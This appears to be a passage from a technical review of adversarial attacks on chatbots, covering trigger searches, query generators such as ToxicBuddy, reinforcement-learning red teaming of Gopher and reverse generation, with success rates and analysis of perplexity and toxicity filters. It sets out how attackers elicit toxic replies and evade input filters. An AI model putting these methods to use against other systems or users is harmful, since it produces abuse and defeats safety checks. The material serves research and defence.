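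The target was again an LSTM chatbot. In one task, the goal was to make it give a reply containing a chosen word. The method succeeded for 65% of 200 common words but only 30% of 50 malicious or obscene ones, even though Liu and colleagues allowed twice as many rounds for these and twice as many queries per round.

A swear word alone doesn't make a reply toxic, however. In one of the three printed successes, the chatbot only swears about food it isn't going to eat. The attack also needs more access than "black-box" suggests, because the reward compares the probability the victim gives the chosen word with that of the most likely alternative, and the reply alone doesn't reveal these probabilities. Each successful malicious word took 39 rounds on average, with up to 250 queries per round, or up to nearly 10,000 queries in total.

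In the other task, the goal was a reply similar in meaning to a chosen sentence, and the reward needed only the text of the reply. Liu and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the average embeddings of the two sentences. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, the method succeeded for 85% to 100% of the sentences, depending on their length and source. When the threshold was 0.8, it succeeded for only 34.5% of the shortest sentences, even though the chatbot was known to give them as replies.

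These experiments don't measure toxicity, since they drew their target sentences at random from the chatbot's own replies and from Twitter. The similarity score would also be a poor guide for an attacker who wanted abusive replies. In one printed example, the target sentence contains a swear word and the chatbot's reply doesn't, yet the pair scores 0.826. *Say What I Want* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, used a generator that writes a query for any target reply, which avoids a new search each time.

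### The cost of choosing the reply in advance

The chance that a query $x$ draws a toxic reply is the sum of the chances of all the toxic replies there are:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{toxic}} P(y \mid x).$$

A search for one fixed reply is designed to raise a single term of this sum. If the chatbot answers with a different insult, that counts as a failure and the search continues. He and Glass's zeros for the Ubuntu chatbot under greedy decoding therefore mean only that the search found no input that produced any of a thousand particular sentences. The chatbot may still have given other impolite replies.

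A fixed reply is even less practical for a universal trigger. Wallace and colleagues point out that a good language model continues the user's text grammatically, so no single sentence could follow every input. They therefore aimed at a set of texts with similar content, and counted any racist output as a success, whether or not it matched one of them.

Choosing the target reply in advance makes success easy to verify. He and Glass could check for an exact match or measure the target's probability, and they had decided what counts as malicious when they wrote the list of targets. A search that accepts any toxic reply needs a person or a toxicity classifier to judge each one.

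### The same search on DialoGPT

Mehrabi and colleagues ran the UAT search on the small DialoGPT, again with six tokens. They had DialoGPT hold 100 conversations with itself, half starting from encyclopedia topics and half from Reddit, and inserted the attack in the third turn. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic.

This is well below the 63% for GPT-2, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-2 received only the trigger and then generated a long passage, where racist content could appear at many points. DialoGPT also had the earlier turns to respond to, and its replies are short.

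The triggers are gibberish. One that Mehrabi and colleagues print begins with "racist" minus its first letter, joins a surname to "neighborhoods", and ends partway through a nationality. The objective doesn't reward readable text, and the vocabulary contains many word fragments, so nothing keeps the search from choosing them.

This makes the triggers easy to catch. Mehrabi and colleagues note that a language model can be used to detect them as anomalies, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still describes such strings as easy to detect with simple rules. An operator who knows a particular trigger can also block it, but the attacker can probably find another by running the search again. Wallace and colleagues had already suggested looking for grammatical triggers, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) did so for classifiers.

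Mehrabi and colleagues add that gibberish can't work on a voice assistant. Speech recognition software turns speech into ordinary words, so a string of fragments would never reach the chatbot.

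## How can a trigger be made to fit the conversation?

A string of word fragments is recognizable as an attack before the chatbot has answered. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore changed the UAT search in two ways to find triggers that read like normal remarks and follow from the conversation. UAT-LM keeps the six-token trigger but also favors sequences that a language model assigns a high probability. UTSC searches for just one word and has a chatbot write a message from it.

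### Perplexity

Gibberish consists of tokens to which a language model gives very low probabilities. Perplexity combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a text into a single number. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})\right).$$

Calculating perplexity amounts to multiplying the token probabilities together, taking the $n$-th root and inverting the result. A perplexity of 14 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 14 equally likely options.

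Suppose a model assigns the four words of a message probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/40. Their product is 1/40,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 40,000, or about 14. If a fragment with a probability of 1/500,000 replaces the third word, the perplexity rises to about 250. In a message of 20 words, the same fragment would raise it only from 14 to about 24, because the other 19 words dilute its effect.

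Mehrabi and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2. DialoGPT's messages averaged about 39 without an attack, and the UAT triggers averaged about ten million. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would give any text a perplexity of about 50,000. The triggers score far higher because GPT-2 gives most tokens much less than an equal share at any given point. By this measure, the triggers look no better than tokens drawn at random.

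### Adding fluency to the search

UAT-LM, short for "universal adversarial trigger with language model loss", adds a second term to the objective. The first term is the log-probability of a toxic text $y$ after the trigger $t$, as in the original search. The second is the log-probability of the trigger itself:

$$F_{\text{LM}}(t) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \Big[\log P(y \mid t) + \log P(t)\Big] = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \log P(t, y).$$

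The right-hand side follows from the rules of probability. UAT-LM searches for a string that the model would plausibly generate on its own and then follow with toxic text. In ordinary writing, the text just before an insult is often hostile too. This may be why Mehrabi and colleagues found that the extra term made the triggers more toxic as well as more fluent.

The average perplexity fell from ten million to about 10,000, still roughly 250 times that of the unattacked messages. The formula helps explain why the triggers stay so odd. A toxic text of 20 tokens contributes 20 log-probabilities to the sum and a six-token trigger only six, so the search will keep a strange trigger if it makes the toxic text sufficiently more likely. Swapping one token at a time also makes sensible triggers harder to find, because the steps between one sensible phrase and another may score too badly for the search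 to pass through them.

Even a perfectly fluent trigger could be out of place, because the search objective does not include the conversation. The search produces one string for use in every conversation. A grammatical insult about the neighbours would score well on this objective but look odd in a conversation about cats.

### Having a chatbot write the query

The second method, "unigram trigger with selection criteria" (UTSC), takes the conversation into account by giving it to a dialogue model. The attacker first collects several unigram (single-token) triggers by running the UAT search from different starting words, such as "the" or "a", which can lead to different triggers.

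The attacker then gives DialoGPT the conversation so far and one of these triggers, and DialoGPT generates a message. The attacker repeats this with the other triggers to get a set of candidate messages, ten in the experiments. Because of its training, DialoGPT is likely to generate a message that follows from the conversation, and the trigger makes that message more likely to be hostile. Mehrabi and colleagues expected that forcing one word would reduce the message's fluency only slightly.

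A toxicity classifier then scores each candidate. The standard version averages the scores from Toxic-bert, the Perspective API and ParlAI's safety classifier. One of three rules then picks the query to send. UTSC-1 picks the candidate with the highest score. UTSC-2 picks the lowest-scoring candidate at or above a threshold, which is the mildest message that counts as toxic. If no candidate reaches the threshold, UTSC-2 picks the one with the highest score. UTSC-3 picks the candidate with the lowest score.

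Suppose that the ten candidates score 0.08, 0.81, 0.34, 0.55, 0.12, 0.62, 0.47, 0.05, 0.73 and 0.29, and that the threshold is 0.5.

| Rule | Score of the chosen query | Choice if the four candidates above 0.5 were missing |
|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| UTSC-2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

All three rules use only the query. The attacker doesn't try the candidates on the victim chatbot first, and sends a single message per conversation. An attacker with a copy of the victim could test all ten candidates and send the one that drew the worst reply, which would presumably succeed more often. Mehrabi and colleagues also tried choosing by message length, but it made no clear difference. They mention perplexity as another possible criterion but did not use it.

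### A hundred conversations

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the new attacks the same way as UAT, in a closed-world test with the small DialoGPT as both attacker and victim. Each of the 100 conversations ran for ten turns. The topics were mostly neutral in the Wikipedia half and more sensitive in the Reddit half. They seem to count every message as a turn, since the third-turn attack in their printed examples is the third message after the opening sentence. The attacker therefore had very little conversation to fit in with.

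The three classifiers scored the replies to all the attacks, and crowdworkers rated the conversations with UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Three workers read each of these 300 conversations and rated, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), the fluency of the attacker's message, its relevance to the earlier messages and the coherence of the whole conversation. They also marked whether the victim's reply was toxic.

The workers judged roughly 20% of replies toxic for each of UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1, so fitting the conversation better did not noticeably reduce the success rate. With only 100 conversations per attack, however, an observed rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. UAT-LM and UTSC-1 did better than UAT when replies were scored with Toxic-bert or the Perspective API, but UAT did best with the safety classifier.

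UTSC-1 worked about as well in the Wikipedia conversations as in the Reddit ones, or better. In the large forum samples, by contrast, political comments drew more toxic replies than comments meant to be funny. With UTSC-1, the hostility comes from the attacker's own message, so the original topic may matter less.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tried to provoke DialoGPT by hand and succeeded in 10% of cases. They don't say how many attempts they made, and they chose the topic themselves instead of starting from a given sentence, so this rate is only roughly comparable with those of the automatic attacks.

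UTSC-1 did best on quality. Workers mostly rated its messages moderate to good for fluency, and it also had the highest average ratings for relevance and coherence. UAT did very poorly on all three. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was between 0.44 and 0.59, which is respectable for judgements of this kind. UTSC-1's messages had an average perplexity of about 160.

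### Are the triggers imperceptible?

Mehrabi and colleagues call their attacks "imperceptible", meaning that they fit the conversation in coherence, relevance and fluency. This is weaker than the word's usual meaning, because a message can meet all three criteria and still be an obvious insult.

The crowdworkers' ratings don't show that people would fail to notice the attacks. Nobody asked the workers to pick out the attacker's message from ordinary ones, and they did not rate any conversations without an attack. DialoGPT often writes odd messages even when it isn't under attack, so a moderate rating could mean that a UTSC-1 message blends in perfectly or that it stands out. The workers rated only messages chosen by UTSC-1, so there is no human evidence on how well the milder messages from the other two selection rules fit.

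The attack looks more natural in the paper's invented zoo dialogue than in its real examples. In one real example, Mehrabi and colleagues start a conversation with a sentence about adoring cats, and the victim calls a cat cute. Under UTSC-1, the attacker's next message is two words long and calls the cat racist. Under UTSC-3, it is the phrase "letter of disapproval", which is inoffensive but unrelated to cats. The chatbot replies to either message that it hates cats. A caption in the paper swaps the two rules and describes the UTSC-1 message as the non-toxic one, which contradicts both the definitions and the average scores.

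These messages show why fluency, relevance and inoffensiveness need separate tests. The remark about the racist cat is offensive even though it keeps to the topic, and the letter of disapproval is off topic but inoffensive. An operator would also need a different tool to detect each kind of failure. Perplexity detects text that isn't fluent, and a toxicity classifier detects offensive text. To catch an irrelevant message, the operator would have to compare it with the conversation, for instance by calculating its perplexity given the earlier messages.

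### Would a perplexity filter catch them?

A filter that blocks high-perplexity messages would easily catch UAT triggers, and probably UAT-LM triggers too. UTSC-1 triggers would be much harder to catch. Their average perplexity of 160 is about four times the 39 of the unattacked messages, but those messages were written by DialoGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-2, which was the model used to measure perplexity. They are therefore probably more predictable to GPT-2 than messages from real users.

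*Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports fluency scores for existing dialogue messages that support this. The logarithm of perplexity averaged 5.8 on one dataset and 5.3 on another, which was collected from Twitter. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to perplexities of about 340 and 200. The two studies may have used different language models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a threshold low enough to stop UTSC-1 would also block many ordinary messages.

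Later work on attacks against assistants ran into the same difficulty. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that flags any prompt with a higher perplexity than the maximum found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter caught every garbled prompt from an automatic search, but it also flagged about one in ten normal instructions. The study then added low perplexity to the attacker's objective, much as UAT-LM does. With a small weight on this term, the prompts almost always got past the filter, but the search could not make them both low in perplexity and effective.

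A variant called windowed perplexity calculates the score over short stretches of text, so a long, ordinary message can't dilute the effect of a few strange tokens. It stopped these prompts more reliably. It might also help against a UTSC message with one odd word among ordinary ones, although many chat messages are so short that a window would cover the whole text.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity threshold against hostile instructions hidden in material that an assistant reads, such as emails. The threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produced readable text. The report also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists technical documents,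 specialist jargon and multilingual text as other harmless inputs that can have high perplexity.

A perplexity filter may be useless against attacks that are fluent from the start. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) evaluated a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of attacks that rely on meaning rather than strange tokens. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. The study concludes that such detectors work against the garbled attacks they were built for, but not against those that rely on meaning.

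### How offensive are the queries?

An operator could instead run a toxicity classifier on what users write. Mehrabi and colleagues report Perspective API scores for the attacker's queries and the victim's replies in the 100 conversations.

| Rule | Average score of query | Highest score of query | Average score of reply | Highest score of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
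| UTSC-2 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| UTSC-3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The average UTSC-1 query scores well above the usual toxicity cutoff of 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.14, so if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, nearly four in five queries would be above the cutoff. A simple input filter would therefore stop most queries from the attack that Mehrabi and colleagues describe as their strongest. It would stop fewer UTSC-2 queries, whose average score is below 0.5 even though the rule is meant to select messages above a threshold. This may be because the rule averages three classifiers, while the table shows only Perspective API scores. Some conversations may also have had no candidate above the threshold.

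Every UTSC-3 query would pass, since the highest score is 0.45. But UTSC-3 was the least successful of all the attacks. The replies it drew had an average score of only 0.11, though at least one was toxic, with a score of 0.64. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the toxicity of the attacker's message plays a large part in the attack's success. They used toxicity classifiers both to choose the queries and to judge the replies, but when UTSC-1 used only one classifier to choose queries, it still worked as measured by the other two.

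### Adding inoffensiveness to the requirements

Ren and colleagues proposed a stricter standard. Their attack edits a real message from a conversation, and the edited message must keep roughly the same meaning, stay fluent and be no more "malevolent" (roughly, "toxic") than the original. In one example, a user who has just been insulted asks why having an opinion deserves the insult. The attack turns this into a question about why the user's own opinions are always stupid, and the chatbot replies that the user is stupid.

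A network reads the conversation and decides for each token whether to keep it, replace it, delete it or insert another. It can revise the message several times. It learns by trial and error against DialoGPT, with a reward for malevolent replies and penalties for breaking the three requirements. Ren and colleagues set the permitted increase in malevolence to zero, but penalties discourage violations without preventing them. The finished attack met the fluency target on average but missed the malevolence target by a wide margin.

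The table gives the average increase in malevolence, on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and the share of queries that drew a malevolent reply, corrected for repeated queries.

| Version of the message | Added malevolence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unedited | 0 | 9.2% |
| Edited, trained equally on malevolent and non-malevolent examples | 0.06 | 10.0% |
| Edited, without practice against DialoGPT | 0.12 | 12.2% |
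| Edited, full training | 0.29 | 28.4% |
| Hateful words put in at random | 0.38 | 10.4% |

When the edits added little malevolence, the attack worked barely better than the original messages. This agrees with the weak results for UTSC-3. When Ren and colleagues allowed up to 18 attempts on each message, the success rate reached 94%, but the edits added 0.55 to the malevolence score and made the messages less fluent.

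The last row shows that offensive words alone are not enough. Random insertions made the messages more malevolent than the full attack did, yet barely raised the success rate. They also made the text much less fluent, so DialoGPT may have had trouble responding to it as an insult. An attack apparently needs hostility in a form that the chatbot can build on in its reply.

Given the 9.2% for unedited messages, some of the toxic replies that Mehrabi and colleagues counted in the 20% for UTSC-1 would probably have appeared without any attack, although the two studies used different conversations and different judges.

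On the Twitter dataset, the full attack raised the malevolence score by only 0.14 but roughly doubled the success rate, from 8.6% to 17.7%. So a fairly small increase in hostility can work in some conversations, even though the average effect of mild edits on the other dataset was close to zero.

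## Can harmless-looking questions set off toxic replies?

Tens of thousands of non-toxic forum posts drew toxic replies when Si and colleagues sent them to chatbots. An attacker can train a text generator on such posts to write more queries like them. But queries with low toxicity scores rarely drew toxic replies in attacks that built a message around a trigger word or edited an existing message.

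### How ToxicBuddy works

To build ToxicBuddy, Si and colleagues took the million /pol/ posts they had sent to the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, and kept every non-toxic post that had drawn a toxic reply. Going by the published shares, this left about 52,000 posts for BlenderBot and 27,000 for TwitterBot. They left out the Reddit comments because these had drawn toxic replies less often.

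They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters, or 117 million in other papers) on one of the two collections. During fine-tuning, the generator gets no reward for eliciting toxic replies and never interacts with a victim chatbot, so it learns only what successful posts look like.

Finally, they sampled 3,000 new queries from the generator. Nothing prevents it from writing toxic queries, but only 4.6% were toxic with the BlenderBot collection and 7.7% with the TwitterBot one. An attacker could use a classifier to remove these before sending any queries.

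Si and colleagues also tried two refinements. First, they took the 30 most frequent two-word or three-word phrases from the successful posts and used them as fixed openings for the generator to continue. Second, they trained the generator on fewer posts. They grouped the posts into 100 clusters, as before, and kept only the 25 clusters that had drawn the most toxic replies on average, or the 25 with the mildest queries.

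### Results on the chatbots that supplied the data

In the closed-world test, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 2.70% on BlenderBot and 23.47% on TwitterBot.

Against BlenderBot, the generated queries did worse than the original /pol/ posts. The original posts had a rate of 5.21%, even though more than a quarter of them were toxic and so couldn't count. Among non-toxic queries alone, 7.3% of the original posts drew a toxic reply, compared with 2.8% of the generated ones. Si and colleagues suggest that this BlenderBot is so sensitive to its input that a minor change to a query makes the attack fail. They had suspected earlier that its toxic replies often depend on particular rare words. If so, a generator that learns typical patterns would lose many of those words.

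TwitterBot gave toxic replies to 3.7% of the original non-toxic posts and about 25% of those from the generator. The refinements raised the rate further.

| Version of ToxicBuddy, tested on TwitterBot | Non-toxic-to-toxic rate | Average toxicity of queries | Repetition (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters, free opening | 23.47% | 0.223 | 0.413 |
| Two-word openings | 19.57% | 0.244 | 0.545 |
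| Three-word openings | 32.60% | 0.235 | 0.615 |
| 25 clusters with the mildest queries | 31.70% | 0.152 | 0.563 |
| 25 clusters with the most toxic replies | 37.67% | 0.185 | 0.515 |

Self-BLEU measures how much of each query's wording, here counted in word pairs, also occurs in the other queries. It runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more repetition. Each refinement made the queries more repetitive, and Si and colleagues describe a trade-off between success and variety. An auditor would want variety, to find as many different failures as possible, whereas an attacker might need only one kind of question that keeps working. The trade-off isn't strict, though, since the most successful version was less repetitive than the other refined versions, and the two-word openings reduced both variety and success.

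The earlier finding that milder queries drew more toxic replies covered only queries that had already succeeded. Surprisingly, training on the mildest clusters also raised the success rate of new queries, at least on TwitterBot.

Some evidence also suggests that questions are especially effective triggers. Si and colleagues list eight three-word openings that triggered toxic replies. Seven begin a question, and five of those start with "why". A "why" question often takes something for granted, so a chatbot that answers it directly also accepts its premise. But fixing the opening words also narrows the subject, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the question form from that of the topic.

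### Results on other chatbots

For the open-world test, Si and colleagues sent the queries derived from TwitterBot to the medium (360 million parameters) and large (2.7 billion) versions of BlenderBot and to the medium DialoGPT. For comparison, they also tested these chatbots on messages that crowdworkers had written for other studies.

| Queries | BlenderBot, medium | BlenderBot, large | DialoGPT |
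|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, 25 clusters with the most toxic replies | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% |
| ToxicBuddy, three-word openings | 3.97% | 9.90% | 10.70% |
| Adversarial messages by crowdworkers | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| Openly offensive messages by crowdworkers | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Polite chat by crowdworkers | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |

The attack transfers to other chatbots, but it works much less often on them. The best version worked 37.67% of the time on TwitterBot and at most about 10% of the time on the others. The two refinements did about equally well. On DialoGPT, they differed by eight replies out of 3,000.

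These are Perspective API scores. Si and colleagues also report how many replies ParlAI's safety classifier flagged. The results are similar on the large BlenderBot, where the classifier flagged 5.80% of replies with the plain version and 9.43% with the version that uses selected clusters. On DialoGPT, it flagged 3.70% with the plain version and slightly less with either refinement, so the improvement there depends on which classifier is used.

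The comparison with human-written messages overstates ToxicBuddy's advantage. Only non-toxic queries can count as successes in the table, so openly offensive messages appear to achieve almost nothing. The adversarial messages had an average toxicity score of 0.423, so many of them couldn't count either. Si and colleagues don't say how many, but 28% of the /pol/ posts were toxic with an average of 0.346, so 40% is a reasonable guess. On this estimate, plain ToxicBuddy's non-toxic queries drew toxic replies much more often than the non-toxic adversarial messages did on DialoGPT (about 9.0% against 2.8%), slightly more often on the large BlenderBot (7.2% against 5.8%) and about equally often on the medium one (3.5% against 3.4%). The crowdworkers also wrote their messages for longer conversations, and some probably make less sense on their own.

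It would have been more useful to compare the generator with the original /pol/ posts, but Si and colleagues did not send those posts to these three chatbots. The posts outperformed the generator on the small BlenderBot, so it is unclear how much the generator adds on the larger ones.

A low toxicity score isn't enough to make a query trigger toxic replies. Si and colleagues tried 3,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences for testing text generators, and got toxic replies at most 0.23% of the time. However, chatbots may respond differently to unfinished sentences.

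### How harmless are the questions?

Some of the queries Si and colleagues print would look harmless to anyone. In one, the user asks whether somebody really did anything wrong, and the medium BlenderBot replies that he was just being a jerk. Other queries are provocative but contain no insulting word. One asks why Americans are so blind, and DialoGPT answers that they are stupid. Another asks what to do for the good members of a religious minority, and DialoGPT tells the user not to be one.

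The replies also vary in seriousness. In the printed exchange, the large BlenderBot is asked why it would still support certain people, and it calls itself a sucker. It insults only itself, but the reply counts as toxic just as the remark about the minority does.

### The comparison with UAT-LM

Si and colleagues also compared plain ToxicBuddy with UAT-LM, the fluency-guided trigger search by Mehrabi and colleagues. On DialoGPT, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 8.27% for ToxicBuddy and 2.00% for UAT-LM. On the medium BlenderBot, the rates were 3.27% and zero, respectively. They couldn't run UAT-LM on the large BlenderBot because they lacked enough GPU memory.

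However, Si and colleagues did not test UTSC, another of Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks, whose messages read much more naturally than UAT-LM's. They also put the UAT-LM trigger in front of a Reddit sentence and sent both as a single query with no earlier conversation. In Mehrabi and colleagues' experiments, the attack followed earlier messages, and human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic.

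The measure also favours ToxicBuddy because it excludes toxic replies to queries above the toxicity cutoff. Mehrabi and colleagues designed UAT-LM to draw toxic replies whether or not the query was toxic. Its queries averaged 0.303 for toxicity, so some were probably above the cutoff, and any toxic replies to those aren't counted in the 2.00%. The exclusion would put UTSC-1 at an even greater disadvantage, since most of its queries score above 0.5.

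The fairest comparison for ToxicBuddy would be with UTSC-3, whose queries all scored as non-toxic. The replies to those queries were also mostly mild, so ToxicBuddy might well outperform it. ToxicBuddy would also need less access to the victim chatbot. UAT-LM needs a model's gradients, while ToxicBuddy needs a million exchanges with some other chatbot and none with the victim.

### Questions written by a large language model

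In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a much larger chatbot to find its faults before others did, a practice called red teaming. The chatbot was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter text generator, with a hand-written introduction placed before each conversation to make it behave like a chatbot. The attacker was also Gopher. To judge the replies, Perez and colleagues trained a classifier on the adversarial conversations of Xu and colleagues.

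Perez and colleagues started without any examples of successful attacks. They gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, which produced half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of them (18,444). They then used these results in several ways. In the few-shot method, they put five of the earlier questions into the prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. In supervised learning, they fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions, which is essentially ToxicBuddy's method.

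They also used reinforcement learning, starting from the fine-tuned generator. If the classifier gives a reply the probability $r$ of being offensive, the generator receives the reward

$$-\log(1-r).$$

The reward is about 0.7 for a borderline reply ($r = 0.5$) and about 4.6 when $r = 0.99$. A penalty keeps the generator's word choices close to those of the fine-tuned version, because otherwise it could end up repeating a single successful question. Perez and colleagues tried three strengths of this penalty. The table also includes the opening questions that crowdworkers wrote for Xu and colleagues. Self-BLEU here is on a scale from 0 to 100 and is calculated differently than for ToxicBuddy.

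| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Repetition (Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List heading only | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
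| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The version with the weak penalty succeeded most often, but 78% of its questions contain the word "invisible". The chatbot tends to give bad answers when a user asks what it would do if nobody could see it, so thousands of these questions reveal only one fault in an audit.

A smaller generator with 7 billion parameters had a similar success rate, 4.3%, when given only the list heading. When Perez and colleagues increasingly favoured successful examples in its prompts, the rate rose to 13.4% with hardly any loss of variety, but the share of offensive questions also rose, to 36.1%. A higher success rate can therefore come from more hostile questions as well as from more repetitive ones.

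The share of questions that were inoffensive but drew offensive replies was 3.1% for the list heading, 5.2% for the prompt with examples and 8.7% for reinforcement learning with the strong penalty. The paper attributes the last figure to the weak penalty, but the numbers add up only for the strong one. Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke a chatbot also reached only 3.1%, the same as the language model given a heading for a list of ordinary questions, because so many of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive.

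Many of the questions that set off toxic replies invite the chatbot to imagine misbehaving, such as by asking what it would steal if it could escape afterwards. Others don't, such as a user's question about which superpower it would like. The chatbot chose invisibility and said this would be useful for spying on people. When asked about its pet peeves, it complained about people who ask stupid questions.

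Perez and colleagues traced some of the replies to the training data. When users asked the chatbot what had made it laugh or what it had recently learned, it told a joke about dyslexic people that appears 546 times in Gopher's training text. This is direct evidence that a toxic reply to a neutral question can come from memorised material, which the studies of DialoGPT and BlenderBot had only suggested.

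### Working backwards from a toxic reply

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, fine-tuned the medium DialoGPT to take a reply and generate a message that could have come before it. An attacker gives this reverse model a toxic reply and gets a query in return. The target chatbots were the BlenderBot with about 400 million parameters, the medium DialoGPT and Baidu's Plato2.

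A query that fits a reply isn't always good at provoking it. "What do you think?" could precede almost any toxic remark, but it could precede almost any harmless remark too. Bayes' rule describes the problem. For a query $x$ and a reply $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

The attacker has already fixed $y$, so the best query has a high $P(x \mid y)/P(x)$. Suppose the reverse model gives a generic question a probability of 0.02 given the toxic reply, and the question's overall probability is 0.01, so the ratio is 2. A more specific question with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 has a ratio of 10, so it should make the toxic reply five times as likely as the generic question would, even though the reverse model is less likely to generate it.

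Zhang and colleagues apply this idea token by token. The method favours tokens that the toxic reply makes more likely than they would usually be, as estimated by an ordinary language model. To make the query milder, they also trained another reverse model only on toxic queries, and the method avoids tokens to which that model gives a high probability.

| Adjustment | Average toxicity of query | Success rate | Perplexity of query |
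|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 63% | 26 |
| Milder tokens | 0.24 | 62% | 38 |
| Tokens more specific to the reply | 0.51 | 73% | 31 |
| Both | 0.37 | 72% | 43 |

Choosing milder tokens nearly halved the queries' toxicity and hardly changed their success rate. This is a much better result for mild queries than UTSC-3 or Ren and colleagues' edited messages achieved. But a set of queries with an average toxicity of 0.24 can still include toxic ones, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a success rate for the non-toxic queries alone.

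Their definition of success is also much broader than ToxicBuddy's. They sampled ten replies to each query and calculated the share that were unsafe. A reply was unsafe if it scored above 0.5 on any of eight Perspective API attributes, including flirtation, or if a second classifier, which also takes the query as input, labeled it unsafe. The second classifier can detect when a chatbot agrees to something harmful. In one example, the user says that poking people with sticks is fun and suggests doing it together. The query scores only 0.28 for toxicity, but at least 90% of each chatbot's replies were unsafe, and the replies printed in the paper agree to the plan. Only 10% to 20% of the replies to a direct insult that scored 0.71 were unsafe, because the chatbots mostly answered it politely.

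Zhang and colleagues used the method to build a collection of more than 120,000 queries with success rates of 78% to 83%. These rates are weak evidence of how well the generator works, because they kept only queries that had worked at least half the time on all three chatbots. Of the first 42,906 queries, 22,069 (about 51%) passed this test, which is a better indication. The generator still had a favourable start, because the replies they fed to the reverse model were answers to queries that had already passed.

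Zhang and colleagues also tried a less favourable start, with 128 randomly chosen exchanges whose queries worked 25% of the time on average. The reverse model's first batch of new queries worked 26% of the time, about as often as the queries it was trained on. They then kept the queries that worked at least 30% of the time, retrained the model with them and repeated the process. After three rounds, they had over 1,000 queries with an average success rate close to 50%. Most of that gain probably came from repeatedly selecting the best queries.

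Starting from many different replies made the queries more varied. The reverse model used a wider range of phrases and covered more kinds of offensive content than a generator that, like ToxicBuddy, produces queries without a reply as input.

### Finding toxic replies with fewer queries

All these generators need many exchanges that somebody has already tested. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the attacker to 20,000 queries. Its main target is the large version of BlenderBot. The attacker starts with a pool of messages, such as a million written by the language model Bloom, and sends the chatbot a small random sample. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then uses the replies to similar messages to predict how offensive the reply to each remaining message would be, and estimates how uncertain each prediction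 is.

The attacker next sends the messages that promise the greatest improvement. If $f(x)$ is the offensiveness of the reply to message $x$ and $f^+$ is a reference value from the results so far, the expected improvement is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x) - f^+,\, 0)\big].$$

Suppose a reply counts as offensive if it scores above 0, and two messages are each predicted to draw a reply scoring −0.2. If one prediction is accurate to about 0.05 and the other only to about 0.4, the second message is the better choice because its reply has a real chance of scoring above 0. Lee and colleagues also penalize messages that resemble earlier successes. In the stronger version of the attack, a second Gaussian process selects a few words to replace in each message, so the search can reach messages outside the original pool.

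With the Bloom pool, random messages drew offensive replies 0.8% of the time, compared with 12.0% for the best competing method and 41.2% for the full method. The competing method fine-tuned a generator on successful messages, as ToxicBuddy does, and had the advantage of access to BlenderBot's replies to the entire pool. The full method's successful messages were also more varied.

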